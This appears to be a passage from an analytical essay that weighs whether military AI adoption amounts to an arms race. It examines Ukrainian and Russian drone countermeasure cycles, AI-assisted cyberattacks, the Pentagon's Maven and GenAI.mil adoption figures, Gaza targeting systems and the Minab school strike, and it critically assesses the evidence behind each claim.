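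Scharre largely allows for this. The 2021 article describes the competition as a security dilemma and adds that it could become an arms race in the biologists' sense, as when predators and prey evolve to outrun each other. Each military would automate more decisions to keep up with the other's speed, but neither would gain a lasting advantage, and the race might hardly show up in military budgets.

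Because software is cheap, the 2027 request is also weaker evidence of an arms race than its size suggests. Nearly four fifths of the AI money is for computing infrastructure. Another $6.8 billion is for putting AI into military systems and office work, and $2.2 billion is for research on AI itself. The rise in AI's share of the budget would mostly reflect the price of data centres. The infrastructure request covers several years, yet it is less than a sixth of what the big technology companies invested in 2025.

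None of this contradicts Scharre's claim that the real competition is over adoption. If both countries have access to similar AI, additional spending helps only as far as their forces learn to use what they buy. The drone request includes about $4 for equipment for every $1 for training and organisation, and it is too early to say whether the money for training and organisation will be enough.

### Shared investors, suppliers and components

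James Lewis is still mostly right that companies seeking revenue build most AI. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* also claims that the leading companies are not building weapons, but this is harder to maintain now that their models are part of military systems. The Pentagon signed contracts worth an estimated $53 billion with large technology companies between 2018 and 2022, according to Bego. In 2025 it made deals to use AI from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Armed forces adapt similar models for intelligence analysis and targeting, and run some of their software on the same cloud services as banks and retailers.

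Demand for such software can arise without rivalry. When Shanahan helped create the Pentagon's Project Maven in 2017, the immediate problem was that American forces were collecting more drone footage and satellite images than anyone could make sense of, much as an insurance company might have too many claims to read.

China has also encouraged civilian companies to work for its military, under a policy called military-civil fusion. For CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), Cole McFaul, Sam Bresnick and Daniel Chou examined nearly 3,000 notices of AI-related contracts from 2023 and 2024. State-owned defence groups and established research institutes still led, but newer companies without declared state ownership also won many contracts.

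Military and civilian products also share parts and materials. The same advanced chips can train chatbots and military models, which is one reason Washington restricts their sale to China. The Pentagon's 2027 request includes $48.7 billion for critical minerals, some of which go into electronics and batteries and have thousands of commercial uses. In Ukraine, soldiers turned hobbyists' racing drones into weapons. Because of this overlap, a country that makes consumer electronics cheaply can also make drones cheaply, which is why American officials worry about China's factories regardless of what its army displays in parades.

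Private investors have moved into defence as well. Bego reports that venture-backed start-ups in the United States and Europe raised $7.7 billion between January and October 2025, more than twice as much as in all of 2024. Total private investment in defence exceeded $48 billion in 2025, with large sums going to companies working on AI and autonomous drones. The two figures cover different kinds of investment, so the doubling in start-up funding is a more reliable sign of growth than the gap between them. In the European Union, venture-backed investment in dual-use AI, meaning AI with both civilian and military uses, rose by about 80% between 2024 and 2025, though from a low base.

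Bego attributes the boom largely to the expectation of high government spending and to interest in AI's usefulness in war, which Russia's invasion of Ukraine greatly increased. Anduril, for example, opened its Ohio factory, a project of about $1 billion, before it had a production contract. It then needed orders for an expensive plant, which gave it a reason to want the government to take Chinese drones seriously, just as shipbuilders before 1914 had reasons to want more battleships. Under Wallace's definition, spending caused by this kind of domestic pressure does not count towards an arms race, even if everyone involved talks about the rival.

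Military and civilian AI are also harder to compare separately because they share suppliers. A better commercial model can reach a bank and an army in the same month, and probably reaches the army's rivals soon afterwards if the developer publishes it or others learn to copy it. This favours the fast spread between countries that Horowitz expected, even without an arms race. Military rivalry can also support civilian AI. Bego suggests that if investors lose confidence in the large AI companies, strategic competition could pressure governments to support the market. States would then be paying to sustain technology that offices and hospitals also use, partly for fear of falling behind one another.

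## Attack and countermeasure in Ukraine and in computer networks

In Ukraine, soldiers on both sides soon learn whether a new drone gets through, and each side changes its equipment in response, whereas states at peace have to guess how well their rivals' weapons work. The war therefore shows an action-reaction loop much more clearly than budgets or parades do. The loop's speed there is measured by the length of the countermeasure cycle, which runs from when one side fields a weapon or tactic to when the enemy counters it effectively, and from then to the next change.

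### From radio control to fibre optics

The most common weapon in this contest is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft whose pilot watches video from its camera and steers it into the target. In 2022 seven Ukrainian companies were making about 5,000 drones a year, according to the Australian Army Research Centre. By 2024 Ukraine was making about 2 million a year, including more than 1.5 million FPVs, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025). Kateryna Bondar interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers for the paper.

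Most of these drones depend on radio, so defenders began to jam them by drowning out the signal with noise. Russian units place small jammers beside valuable equipment, each protecting a radius of 200–300 metres, and use larger ones to disrupt wider areas. Jamming was already effective in 2022. The American company Skydio had built its X2 drone to US military requirements from the early 2010s, when American forces faced little jamming. The X2 used fixed frequencies and often lost contact with its pilots in Ukraine. Skydio's staff visited the country more than 30 times between 2022 and 2024 while they worked on a drone that could withstand jamming.

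Ukrainian engineers adapted radio software written for hobbyists so that a drone could detect jamming and switch channels. GIS Reports' *Eyewitness to war* describes these radio links as remarkably resistant to jamming. Their switching pattern is predictable enough that Russia could in theory send false signals, but its units have been much better at broadcasting noise.

In 2024 Russia began using FPV drones that unwind a thin optical fibre behind them as they fly. The fibre carries the pilot's commands and the video, so there is no radio signal to jam. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, says these drones are also harder to detect. Defenders have to stop them physically, with nets, guns or other drones. *Russian Drone Warfare* (2025) credits Russia with using fibre-optic drones first and says they have made it harder for Ukraine to defend its supply routes near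 the front.

*Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) reports that senior Ukrainian leaders at first resisted first-person-view (FPV) and fibre-optic drones because they looked low-tech. Pressure from the front overcame their doubts, but only after Russia had gained an early advantage. By 2026 Ukraine had caught up well enough for one of its fibre-optic drones to come first in a Pentagon competition.

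According to Wiggins (2026), Russian technicians fill the hollow core of the cable spool with explosives, even though the fibre around it weakens the blast's fragments. Ukrainian engineers put electronics there instead.

### Guidance on board

A drone can also survive jamming if an onboard computer flies the last part of the route. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test flight of such a drone, made by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law. The pilot flew towards a car, selected it on a screen and let go of the controls. Image-recognition software then tracked the moving car and steered the drone into it. The software can take over for the last 500 metres, so the drone can lock on to its target before it comes within a small jammer's range.

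The best-known estimate comes from Bondar's study, which found that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones reaching their target from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. As a result, one or two drones could do a job that had taken eight or nine.

The figures come from interviews, and several people from different Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed that they were correct. But some of the companies sell guidance systems, and nobody ran a controlled trial in which similar pilots attacked similar targets with and without the software. Highly skilled pilots already hit 30–50% of the time without help, so the software would only about double their success rate. A drone that reaches its target may also not destroy it, because the software can usually hit a tank somewhere but can't reliably hit its weakest point.

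Steckler gives the price of The Fourth Law's guidance module as $300, while CSIS was told $50 to $100 in 2025. Suppose an FPV drone costs $500 and the module adds $300. Without the module, at a success rate of 15%, an army spends about $3,300 on drones for each hit. With the module, at 75%, it spends about $1,070. Even a smaller improvement would save money, as long as the success rate with the module exceeded 24%.

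That makes the slow early adoption of AI guidance surprising. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI guidance, about 0.5% of the number it built that year. Adoption was slow partly because the modules need fitting. ZIR System, another Ukrainian company, told CSIS that adapting its kit to a new type of drone takes from several weeks to a month. By October 2026 dozens of Ukrainian units were using The Fourth Law's drone. But Steckler found in August 2026 that most FPVs were still only as effective as their pilots, which is hard to reconcile with a technology that makes strikes several times more likely to succeed under ordinary conditions.

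Onboard guidance has also changed which countermeasures work. Jamming the link doesn't stop a drone that no longer needs it, but a decoy can still fool the drone's camera. Both armies use smokescreens, covers that hide heat, and inflatable or wooden copies of weapons. Engineers respond by retraining the recognition software on new footage.

### Drones against drones

In August 2022, Russia began using Iran's Shahed, a cheap, propeller-driven long-range drone that flies into its target, according to Defense.info's *Russian Learning from Ukrainian Drone Warfare* (2025). Ukraine's countermeasures included Zvook, a network of listening stations that cost about $500 each and use AI to recognise aircraft by their sound. When Russia introduces a new type of drone, the Zvook team needs about a week to record enough examples to train the software. The team can then update every station remotely.

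Ukraine also uses cheap interceptor drones. ThePrint reports that the country's defence ministry claims they brought down 33,000 drones of various types in March 2026. RUSI's *Octopus Adds an Additional Layer to Ukraine’s Air Defences* (2025) describes a British interceptor designed to compete on price with the drones it destroys. Britain developed it in anticipation of a growing threat, so countermeasures do not always follow a defeat.

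Russia has since turned to jet-powered versions of the Shahed, which are faster and harder to intercept. Ukraine's prime minister expected it to launch as many as 6,500 in November 2026 (Myronyshena, 2026, *Russia could launch 6,500 jet-powered Shahed-type drones at Ukraine in November*). Ukraine's commander-in-chief said its forces were shooting down 80% of the jet-powered drones, but called even the remaining 20% an awful situation (Fenbert, 6 December 2026, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*). At that rate, 1,300 of 6,500 drones would get through in a month.

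An answer can also wear off. Russian guided bombs became much more accurate in 2026 despite Ukrainian jamming, according to Militarnyi's *Researchers* (2026).

### How long the cycle takes

According to the most detailed estimate, from the Australian defence publication The Strategist, new battlefield technology in Ukraine lasted about seven months in 2022 before something replaced it. That fell to five or six months in 2023, three or four in 2024 and four to six weeks by early 2025. In mid-2025 Defense.info reported a longer interval, with Russian changes following Ukrainian innovations by three to six months.

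Both could be right, because the length of the cycle depends on the size of the change. Ruzic (2026), in *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, finds that the makers of Russia's Lancet attack drone respond within weeks when its operators report problems such as short range or weak communications. New kinds of weapon have taken much longer:

| Change | Approximate time |
|---|---|
| Teaching Ukraine's listening stations the sound of a new drone | 1 week |
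| Modifying the Lancet after operators report a problem | weeks |
| Russian response to a Ukrainian innovation | 3–6 months |
| From effective jamming (2022) to Russia's fibre-optic drones (2024) | 2 years |
| From effective jamming (2022) to Ukraine's first large purchase of AI-guided drones (2024) | 2 years |
| From the first Shahed attacks (August 2022) to interceptor drones on a large scale (by March 2026) | up to 3½ years |

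The last three rows are approximate, because the armies tried other answers in the meantime and the new weapons existed in small numbers before they mattered. They still show that "weeks" describes revisions to equipment that soldiers already have. Armies took years to adopt new ways of controlling or stopping drones, even when fighting for survival. The slowest of these changes took almost as long as Britain's reply to the German navy law of 1908.

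Ukraine has shortened the delay by approving weapons faster. Before 2022, testing and approving an uncrewed system took an average of one to two years. Steckler reports that it can now take as little as two weeks. In the first nine months of 2024, Ukraine approved 140 types or configurations of drone and 33 ground robots. It can move quickly because the systems are cheap and, as a soldier told Steckler, "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it."

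Two weeks is the best case, though. Lyuba Shipovich, who runs a Ukrainian non-profit that helps the army with technology, told The Strategist that her organisation invented a mobile workshop for repairing drones in early 2023 and waited nine months for the certificate, even though it had written the certification criteria itself.

### Pilots and autonomy at the end of 2026

Drones now carry out roughly 80% of strike missions on both sides, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026), but they still depend on people. A typical FPV strike needs three to six people, including a pilot for each drone, someone to watch the sensors, an engineer to prepare the explosive and a commander to approve the attack. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025 and was still recruiting. In January 2026, even the head of The Fourth Law, which profits from autonomy, called the state of drone swarms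 "overstated".

In November 2026, new limits on Starshield, a satellite service from the American company SpaceX, disrupted Ukrainian crews who were trying to intercept Russian drones. Kryzhanivska (2026) relays a report in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that after three days every mission using the service had failed. Drones that could find their targets without help would not have needed the connection.

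Russia has probably gone further. On 2 December it struck Kyiv with autonomously guided drones. Kryzhanivska reports that Russia began developing such systems in 2023 and that some of its designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator. They run on small commercial computers, one of which costs about $100. One Ukrainian analyst thinks Russia attacks Kyiv in daylight, when its drones are easier to shoot down, partly to test and adjust their optical guidance.

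*Defining Autonomy* says that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone and that Russia's V2U has come closest, but later says that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. These statements conflict, perhaps because they rest on different standards. End-to-end autonomy means that the drone receives only a goal, then plans its route, navigates, finds a target and decides how to attack it. A drone can count as an autonomous weapon system without doing all of that. Russia very likely uses some drones that meet this lower standard, though they carry out an unknown and probably small share of its strikes.

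### Copying an enemy's drone

Armies can also respond to a weapon by copying it. The United States reverse-engineered the Iranian-designed Shahed to make its own cheap attack drone, LUCAS (Low-cost Uncrewed Combat Attack System). The manufacturer, SpektreWorks, may have as few as fifteen employees. It won a $30 million contract in summer 2025, and less than a year later American forces were using LUCAS in the war against Iran.

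LUCAS went from contract to combat very quickly. But Russia had been openly launching Shaheds at Ukrainian cities since August 2022, so the United States took about three years to order a copy. LUCAS is also not a defense against the Shahed. Like the Pentagon's plans to buy small drones after watching the war in Ukraine, it is closer to diffusion than to an arms race, even though the design came from an enemy.

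Bondar's study suggests that a drone's hardware is easier to copy than its software. In Ukraine an enemy can reproduce a drone's physical design within weeks, but encryption makes it much harder to extract the guidance software from a captured one. This qualifies Horowitz's expectation that military AI could spread quickly because software is easy to reproduce. But a rival does not always need to copy the software. Ukrainian engineers build on publicly available image-recognition software, which Russian engineers can also use, and investigators have found the same American Nvidia processors in both sides' drones.

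### The same test in computer networks

Criminals and hostile states attack banks, hospitals and software companies, and they change their methods when a defence works. If armies adopt AI quickly because they face an active opponent, these civilian organisations should also be adopting it quickly.

*UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (CyberScoop, 2026) reported in late November that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" in attacks using AI agents since September. The attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to commercial ones. The agency said that AI had made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel. The rise therefore seems to have followed the price and availability of models more than any new move by defenders, and in that respect it looks like the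 ordinary spread of civilian AI.

Defenders have used AI mainly to search for flaws in their own software. By mid-November 2026, researchers and companies had recorded more than 100,000 vulnerabilities that year, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. The security company VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, which implies that the number they exploit has also roughly doubled, to about 1,400. The higher count reflects better searching but does not mean that defenders are winning.

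Repairs have been much less even. Microsoft fixed over 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year, as Krebs on Security reported in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*. Of the flaws that Anthropic's AI has found in other people's software, a VulnCheck review counted 217 as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Some of those reports were probably too recent for anyone to have acted on them. Even so, AI makes a flaw easier to find but doesn't give a small team more hours to check the report, write a repair and make sure that it breaks nothing else.

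Once a software flaw becomes known, attackers and defenders enter an action-reaction loop. On 21 October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws that researchers had found with the help of AI. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among the organisations that temporarily restricted access to their sites while they dealt with the danger. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported that by 26 October attackers had succeeded against decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable. The cycle took five days, which is faster than almost anything in the drone war, and most of the people responding were civilians.

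Many other organisations do not respond like this. The National Cyber Security Centre said that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it had seen. The victims faced active opponents but had not fully adopted known defences. A firm that has never been attacked can easily ignore attacks on other companies and may reasonably spend its money elsewhere, but soldiers at the front cannot ignore the attacks they face.

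### Opponents, armies and peacetime

Sullivan attributes the speed partly to secrecy and to other people bearing the harm. Both conditions would hold even without an active opponent. His example is "Test in Ukraine", a programme that the government-backed agency Brave1 runs for foreign arms companies. The companies get results from real combat without waiting months for testing permits, while Ukrainian soldiers and civilians bear the risk if a weapon fails.

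That describes the foreign companies' position well, but it is less convincing for Ukraine's own army. Soldiers who receive a useless drone are among those who suffer for it, so they stop using it. Military status also can't explain why approval times changed, because Ukraine's weapons were just as military in 2021, when approval typically took one to two years. Ukraine also had an active opponent then, having fought Russian-backed forces in the Donbas region since 2014. Approval became fast only after a full-scale invasion threatened the state's survival.

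An active opponent explains the speed of change better than military status does, but it is not enough by itself. It speeds change most when the danger is immediate, users can quickly see whether a change has helped, and little is lost if the change fails. FPV drones meet all these conditions, but the F-16 fighter does not, and it reached Ukraine slowly during the same war. The United States agreed to supply the jets in May 2023, but the first ones arrived in August 2024, and Ukrainian pilots needed several more months before they could use them consistently. Allied politics caused some of the delay, though training would have taken time anyway. Cost and supply also affect speed. CSIS lists China's ban on selling key drone parts to Ukraine among the pressures that shaped Ukrainian technology.

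The United States and China face none of these conditions in their rivalry. Ruzic argues that other armies can borrow some Ukrainian practices, such as sending engineers to work beside combat units, but cannot reproduce Ukraine's tolerance for risk without a comparable war. Steckler thinks even a limited war would leave most of the obstacles in place, and that some, including the shortage of factories, would remain even after a total war began. This affects American drone programmes, which would have to replace Chinese parts before they could produce on Ukraine's scale.

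Peacetime rivals also lack the information that drives the cycle of attack and countermeasure in Ukraine. They can copy each other's announced programmes, but they can't see which of their own weapons the other side would defeat. Skydio's X2 drone, for example, met the US military's requirements, but these were written for a different kind of enemy from the one it faced in Ukraine.

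## AI in targeting and command

Ukraine changed its drones quickly because an enemy kept defeating them. American software for finding and choosing targets is the best evidence that a larger and less threatened military can also adopt AI quickly. Scott Sullivan argues that military AI spreads abnormally fast, and his evidence includes the targeting systems that Israel used in Gaza and the Pentagon's introduction of commercial language models.

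### Maven from 2017 to 2026

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to help sort its drone footage. Google supplied some of the technology but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* recounts that Palantir, an American company whose software combines data from many sources, took Google's place. In 2022 the Pentagon divided the project between its Chief Digital and AI Office and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial images. Demarest (2022) reports in *Pentagon’s Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says* that Congress delayed this change.

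The current platform, the Maven Smart System, shows commanders a single live map. In 2024, the version at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. Image-recognition software puts a yellow box around possible targets in satellite or drone video. A user can then select a target, compare the distance, time and fuel involved for each weapon that could reach it, order the strike and watch the result. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in March 2026 that this work used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving information between them by hand.

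In November 2024, Palantir and Anthropic announced that they would bring Anthropic's language model, Claude, to classified networks. According to a former NGA official, language models can help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions, suggest courses of action and find patterns across thousands of detections.

Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. An official put the number at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 that September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). In October the Marine Corps opened Maven to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). User counts can exaggerate how much an organisation has changed, but Maven has also replaced older tools, "six, eight, ten" of them according to Stanley (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*).

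Horowitz predicted that armed forces would easily adopt software for sorting drone footage. Maven mostly supports that prediction, though adoption took years. The project took eight years to pass 20,000 users, and about four fifths of today's users have joined since then.

### What the targeting figures count

Steckler relays a claim about Maven's speed from an unnamed NGA official, whom the journalist Katrina Manson interviewed for the book *Project Maven*. The official said American forces could process fewer than 100 targets a day before they had computer vision, the type of AI that recognises objects in images. By this account, computer vision raised the number to 1,000, and adding Claude raised it to 5,000.

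These figures come from one official, whose agency helped to run the system, and they cover targets processed, not targets struck. In the war against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, American forces struck about 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of 342 a day, or 7% of what Maven could supposedly process. If the official is right, choosing targets was no longer the bottleneck, and the pace of the war depended more on aircraft, munitions and supplies. Stanley seemed to agree in September, when he called supply chains for a longer war "a challenge" and said the department's tactical uses of AI were further along than its logistics.

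American forces struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the war, which CSIS calls ten times what was possible before Maven. But Manson said in a Tech Policy Press interview, *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the number of strikes was not necessarily the result of AI, although Central Command credits AI tools with speeding up work that used to take hours or days. Planners can also prepare targets for an opening attack long in advance, so the first day is a poor measure of how quickly they find new ones.

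There is better evidence that Maven saves labour. In the Scarlet Dragon exercises of 2023 and 2024, about 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000 staff. Maven may explain only part of this hundredfold saving, because an exercise is easier than a war and other computing and communications technology also improved over those twenty years. But even part of a saving that large could have changed the work a great deal.

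None of these figures measures accuracy. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. In those data, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. The software has probably improved since then, and people are supposed to check what it finds. But checking 5,000 targets a day as carefully as they once checked 100 would take fifty times as many hours.

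Faster targeting also shows little sign of sparing civilians. In *Maven's dawn*, written for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) examined early American use of military AI in Somalia. Civilian harm increased after the technology arrived, and Shabibi found no evidence that AI had made strikes less harmful. This does not prove that AI caused the increase, since a campaign's targets and intensity can change at the same time as its software.

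The figures also do not measure success in war. Steckler finds that AI greatly increased the speed and scale of American air strikes in Iran but did not bring strategic success or change how the United States fights. Steckler compares this to Vietnam, where the number of bombs dropped was a famously poor measure of progress. Maven is good evidence that one kind of military AI spread quickly, but much weaker evidence that the technology has transformed war.

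### Disputed figures from Gaza

Israel used two systems to generate targets in Gaza. Habsora, or "the Gospel", reportedly suggests buildings and other structures, and Lavender suggests people. Sullivan writes that they allowed the Israeli military to go from identifying 50 targets a year to 100 a day. This compares a yearly total with a daily rate, and would be a 730-fold increase only if the daily rate lasted a full year. Armies also search much harder for targets during a war, so the software may not account for the whole increase.

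At one point Lavender had marked 37,000 people as potential targets, mostly suspected junior members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, according to Vision of Humanity, a site run by the Institute for Economics and Peace. The figure does not show how many of them were militants or how many Israel attacked.

The main dispute is over how carefully people checked the suggested targets. Officially, an analyst reviewed each suggestion and passed it to a more senior intelligence officer for approval. Six Israeli intelligence officers gave a different account to the publications +972 and Local Call. One said that he spent 20 seconds on each target, just long enough to check that it was male, and that he added nothing except "a stamp of approval". Anonymous testimony from six people cannot establish how the whole army behaved, and Sullivan calls the systems' real performance "unknown and hotly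 debated". If the officers' account is typical, part of the gain in speed came from checking less rather than from finding targets faster.

### GenAI.mil

The Pentagon launched GenAI.mil in December 2025 to give its three million staff access to commercial language models, at first Google's Gemini. People use it mainly for office work. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said in September 2026 that 1.7 million people had used it and that about 500,000 seemed to use generative AI almost every day. He said roughly 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI when the second Trump administration took office in January 2025 (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*).

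Other counts conflict with Mazol's. In June, Constantin's *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (2026) described all 1.5 million users as daily users, which Mazol's later figures make very unlikely. Two days after Mazol spoke, Graham's *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (2026) reported a weekly figure higher than Mazol's total for everyone who had ever used the service. The officials were probably counting different things, or one of them was using old data.

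According to Mazol, 57% of Pentagon staff have tried GenAI.mil and about 17% use generative AI nearly every day. Gallup's August figures for all American employees are similar, at 53% for at least occasional use and 16% for daily use. The Pentagon went from far behind the civilian workforce to roughly level with it in nine months. That is very fast, but it looks like catching up, since staff had only what Mazol called "homebrew" models before GenAI.mil gave them a good commercial product.

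Pentagon staff could not use ChatGPT on GenAI.mil until 31 August 2026, nearly four years after its public release. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) describes months of security testing before the military launch.

### The January 2026 strategy

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent senior commanders and officials a six-page AI strategy memo (Department of War, 2026). In it, he calls military AI a race in which "speed wins" and writes that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not behave quite as intended. Sullivan treats the memo as evidence of how military incentives differ from civilian ones.

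Hegseth backs this up with rules:

- The department must be able to deploy the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and this is to be a main criterion in choosing suppliers.
- Officials will review the funding of exercises and experiments that do not "meaningfully incorporate" AI and autonomy.
- A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that is not in law.
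- An office that refuses to share data with the AI office has to justify the refusal within seven days.
- Decisions about future funding will depend mainly on how much people use each AI system and how much it helps their missions.

These rules reward early use, as Sullivan argues. They also make the user figures harder to interpret, because a unit whose budget depends on using AI has a reason to log in even if it doesn't find the software useful.

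The memo can also be read as evidence of resistance to adopting AI within the military. Hegseth tells officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war" and threatens commanders' exercise budgets. He would have little reason to do either if fear of falling behind other states were already driving them to adopt AI quickly.

The strategy's account of the race also focuses less on other states than its language suggests. Hegseth mentions adversaries several times and uses the phrase "AI arms race", but he names no rival country and cites no foreign system that the United States has to respond to. He writes that the race is "fueled by the accelerating pace of commercial AI innovation" in America's private sector, so by his account the Pentagon is mostly trying to keep up with American companies.

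### Rewards for early use

Sullivan gives three reasons why armed forces adopt AI quickly. Rivalry rewards early use, which gives them a motive to hurry. Other people suffer the consequences of errors, and secrecy hides failure, so armed forces lack the checks that would slow a civilian organisation down.

Even a small advantage in speed or precision can matter in war, so armed forces plan for the worst case, in which the enemy gains that advantage first. Nobody knows how large the advantages of AI will be, which makes waiting feel more dangerous. A profitable company, in contrast, has little reason to abandon methods that work. Sullivan's main civilian example is health care, where caution and liability slow adoption.

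Comparing the military with hospitals makes the gap between military and civilian adoption look wide, since other industries use more AI than hospitals do. But the comparison is fair, because mistakes can kill people in both a hospital and a targeting cell. Sullivan has a strong case on that comparison, since Central Command used a language model to help choose targets in a war less than 16 months after Palantir and Anthropic announced they would bring it to classified networks.

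Rivalry can also be a reason to delay adopting military AI, because an unreliable weapon is most dangerous to its owner when the enemy is strong. Ukraine has more reason to hurry than any other country, yet Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone developer at Aero Center, told Livingstone that automatic targeting finds fewer than half of the targets because Russian forces camouflage them. Steckler concludes that trust in AI systems "will ultimately dictate the scale of their use". Commanders who distrust a tool can open accounts to satisfy an order to adopt it, then keep working as they did before.

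### Who pays for mistakes

Sullivan describes two kinds of cost that fall on others, one of which is financial. The Pentagon signed its 2025 contracts with four competing AI companies, and taxpayers will pay for any that fail. Sullivan says no business would accept such losses, but that is hard to believe of the large technology companies, which invest far more in AI. Using several suppliers is also an ordinary precaution. The Pentagon depended on Anthropic alone on its classified networks, and a dispute with the company in 2026 left it without a quick replacement.

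The more serious harm is to civilians in war. The law of armed conflict requires commanders to judge, for each strike, whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage, but it sets no limit on the total harm across strikes. Sullivan points out that software that finds many more lawful targets can therefore greatly increase civilian deaths, even if every strike is legal and every identification is correct.

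A targeting mistake can kill civilians, as it did on the first day of the Iran war, when American missiles hit a primary school in the city of Minab. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a United Nations mission counted 157 dead, most of them children. The site had once been part of a military compound. In September, American officials told reporters that Pentagon investigators blamed flawed intelligence, old images and excessive reliance on AI. According to *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the officials said some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated information about targets. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in intelligence.

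How much AI contributed to the Iran school strike is still disputed. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blamed people. That may be compatible with AI having played a part, because the wrong database entry was a human error, and so was the belief that software would catch it.

Sullivan's premise fits targeting software better than drones because the people who operated Maven were far from Minab. A Ukrainian soldier may die if his drone fails, but an officer who approves the wrong target from a distant headquarters usually will not. Armed forces still suffer some of the consequences of bad targeting. In September 2016, before Maven existed, an American strike in Somalia killed up to 22 soldiers from friendly forces. Hitting a school or a decoy also uses up a missile. After Minab, more than 120 Democratic members of Congress wrote to Hegseth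 to ask how far the military had relied on AI.

Civilian companies' mistakes also harm other people, as Uber's and the social media companies' did, but lawsuits and regulators can make a company bear some of the consequences. A family in Minab has no realistic way to impose consequences on Central Command or Palantir.

### Secrecy

Sullivan argues that failures of civilian AI come to light because somebody outside the organisation notices, as when a judge finds that a chatbot has invented a legal case or a rejected job applicant sues. In war, the truth about a target is often hard to establish, officers have reasons to believe that a strike succeeded, and classification keeps the evidence from outsiders. Military researchers whom Sullivan cites attribute about half of all incidents of civilian harm between 2007 and 2012 to misidentification.

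The aftermath of the Minab strike fits this description well. AP (2026) reported that more than 120 days after the strike, the Pentagon had formally released no findings, although it had evidence of what happened almost immediately. It had still not published its inquiry in late October. In November, the Pentagon declined to say who was running the Maven programme. Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the AI office, which the Trump administration had renamed the Super Intelligence Office, had removed all but its two most senior officials from its website.

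The failure still became partly public despite the secrecy. Commercial satellite images from 2018 showed the school's brightly painted walls and a football pitch, and journalists used evidence of this kind to reconstruct the strike. Central Command later tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to check intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). These changes may be sensible, but the outcome was very different at Uber, which sold its self-driving unit less than three years after its fatal crash.

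Secrecy slows learning within the military too. By 2019, an American analyst had noticed that the site in Minab had changed and recorded this in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the note never reached the people who needed it. Barriers between systems exist partly to protect secrets, though old and incompatible software can also keep systems apart. In a memo reported in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026), the Pentagon complained of "dysfunction" caused by outdated procedures for classifying information.

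Classification also delays adoption. A commercial model needs a lot of work before it can run on a secret network, which is why Maven had only one company's language model for so long. Mazol said that the department cannot use commercial data centres to train models on classified data and has to pay for secure ones. Sullivan's argument accounts for how secrecy shields military AI from outside criticism that would otherwise slow it, but not for these delays.

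### A rival, a war or a product

Sullivan's account does not distinguish between three reasons a military might adopt AI quickly: a rival has it, a war makes it useful, or a good product has become available. Only adoption in response to a rival would support the idea of an arms race.

GenAI.mil is the clearest case of the military adopting AI because a product was available. Its software came from companies that had built it for offices, and staff took it up at about the civilian rate. Help with paperwork would have been about as useful to them even if China had no AI.

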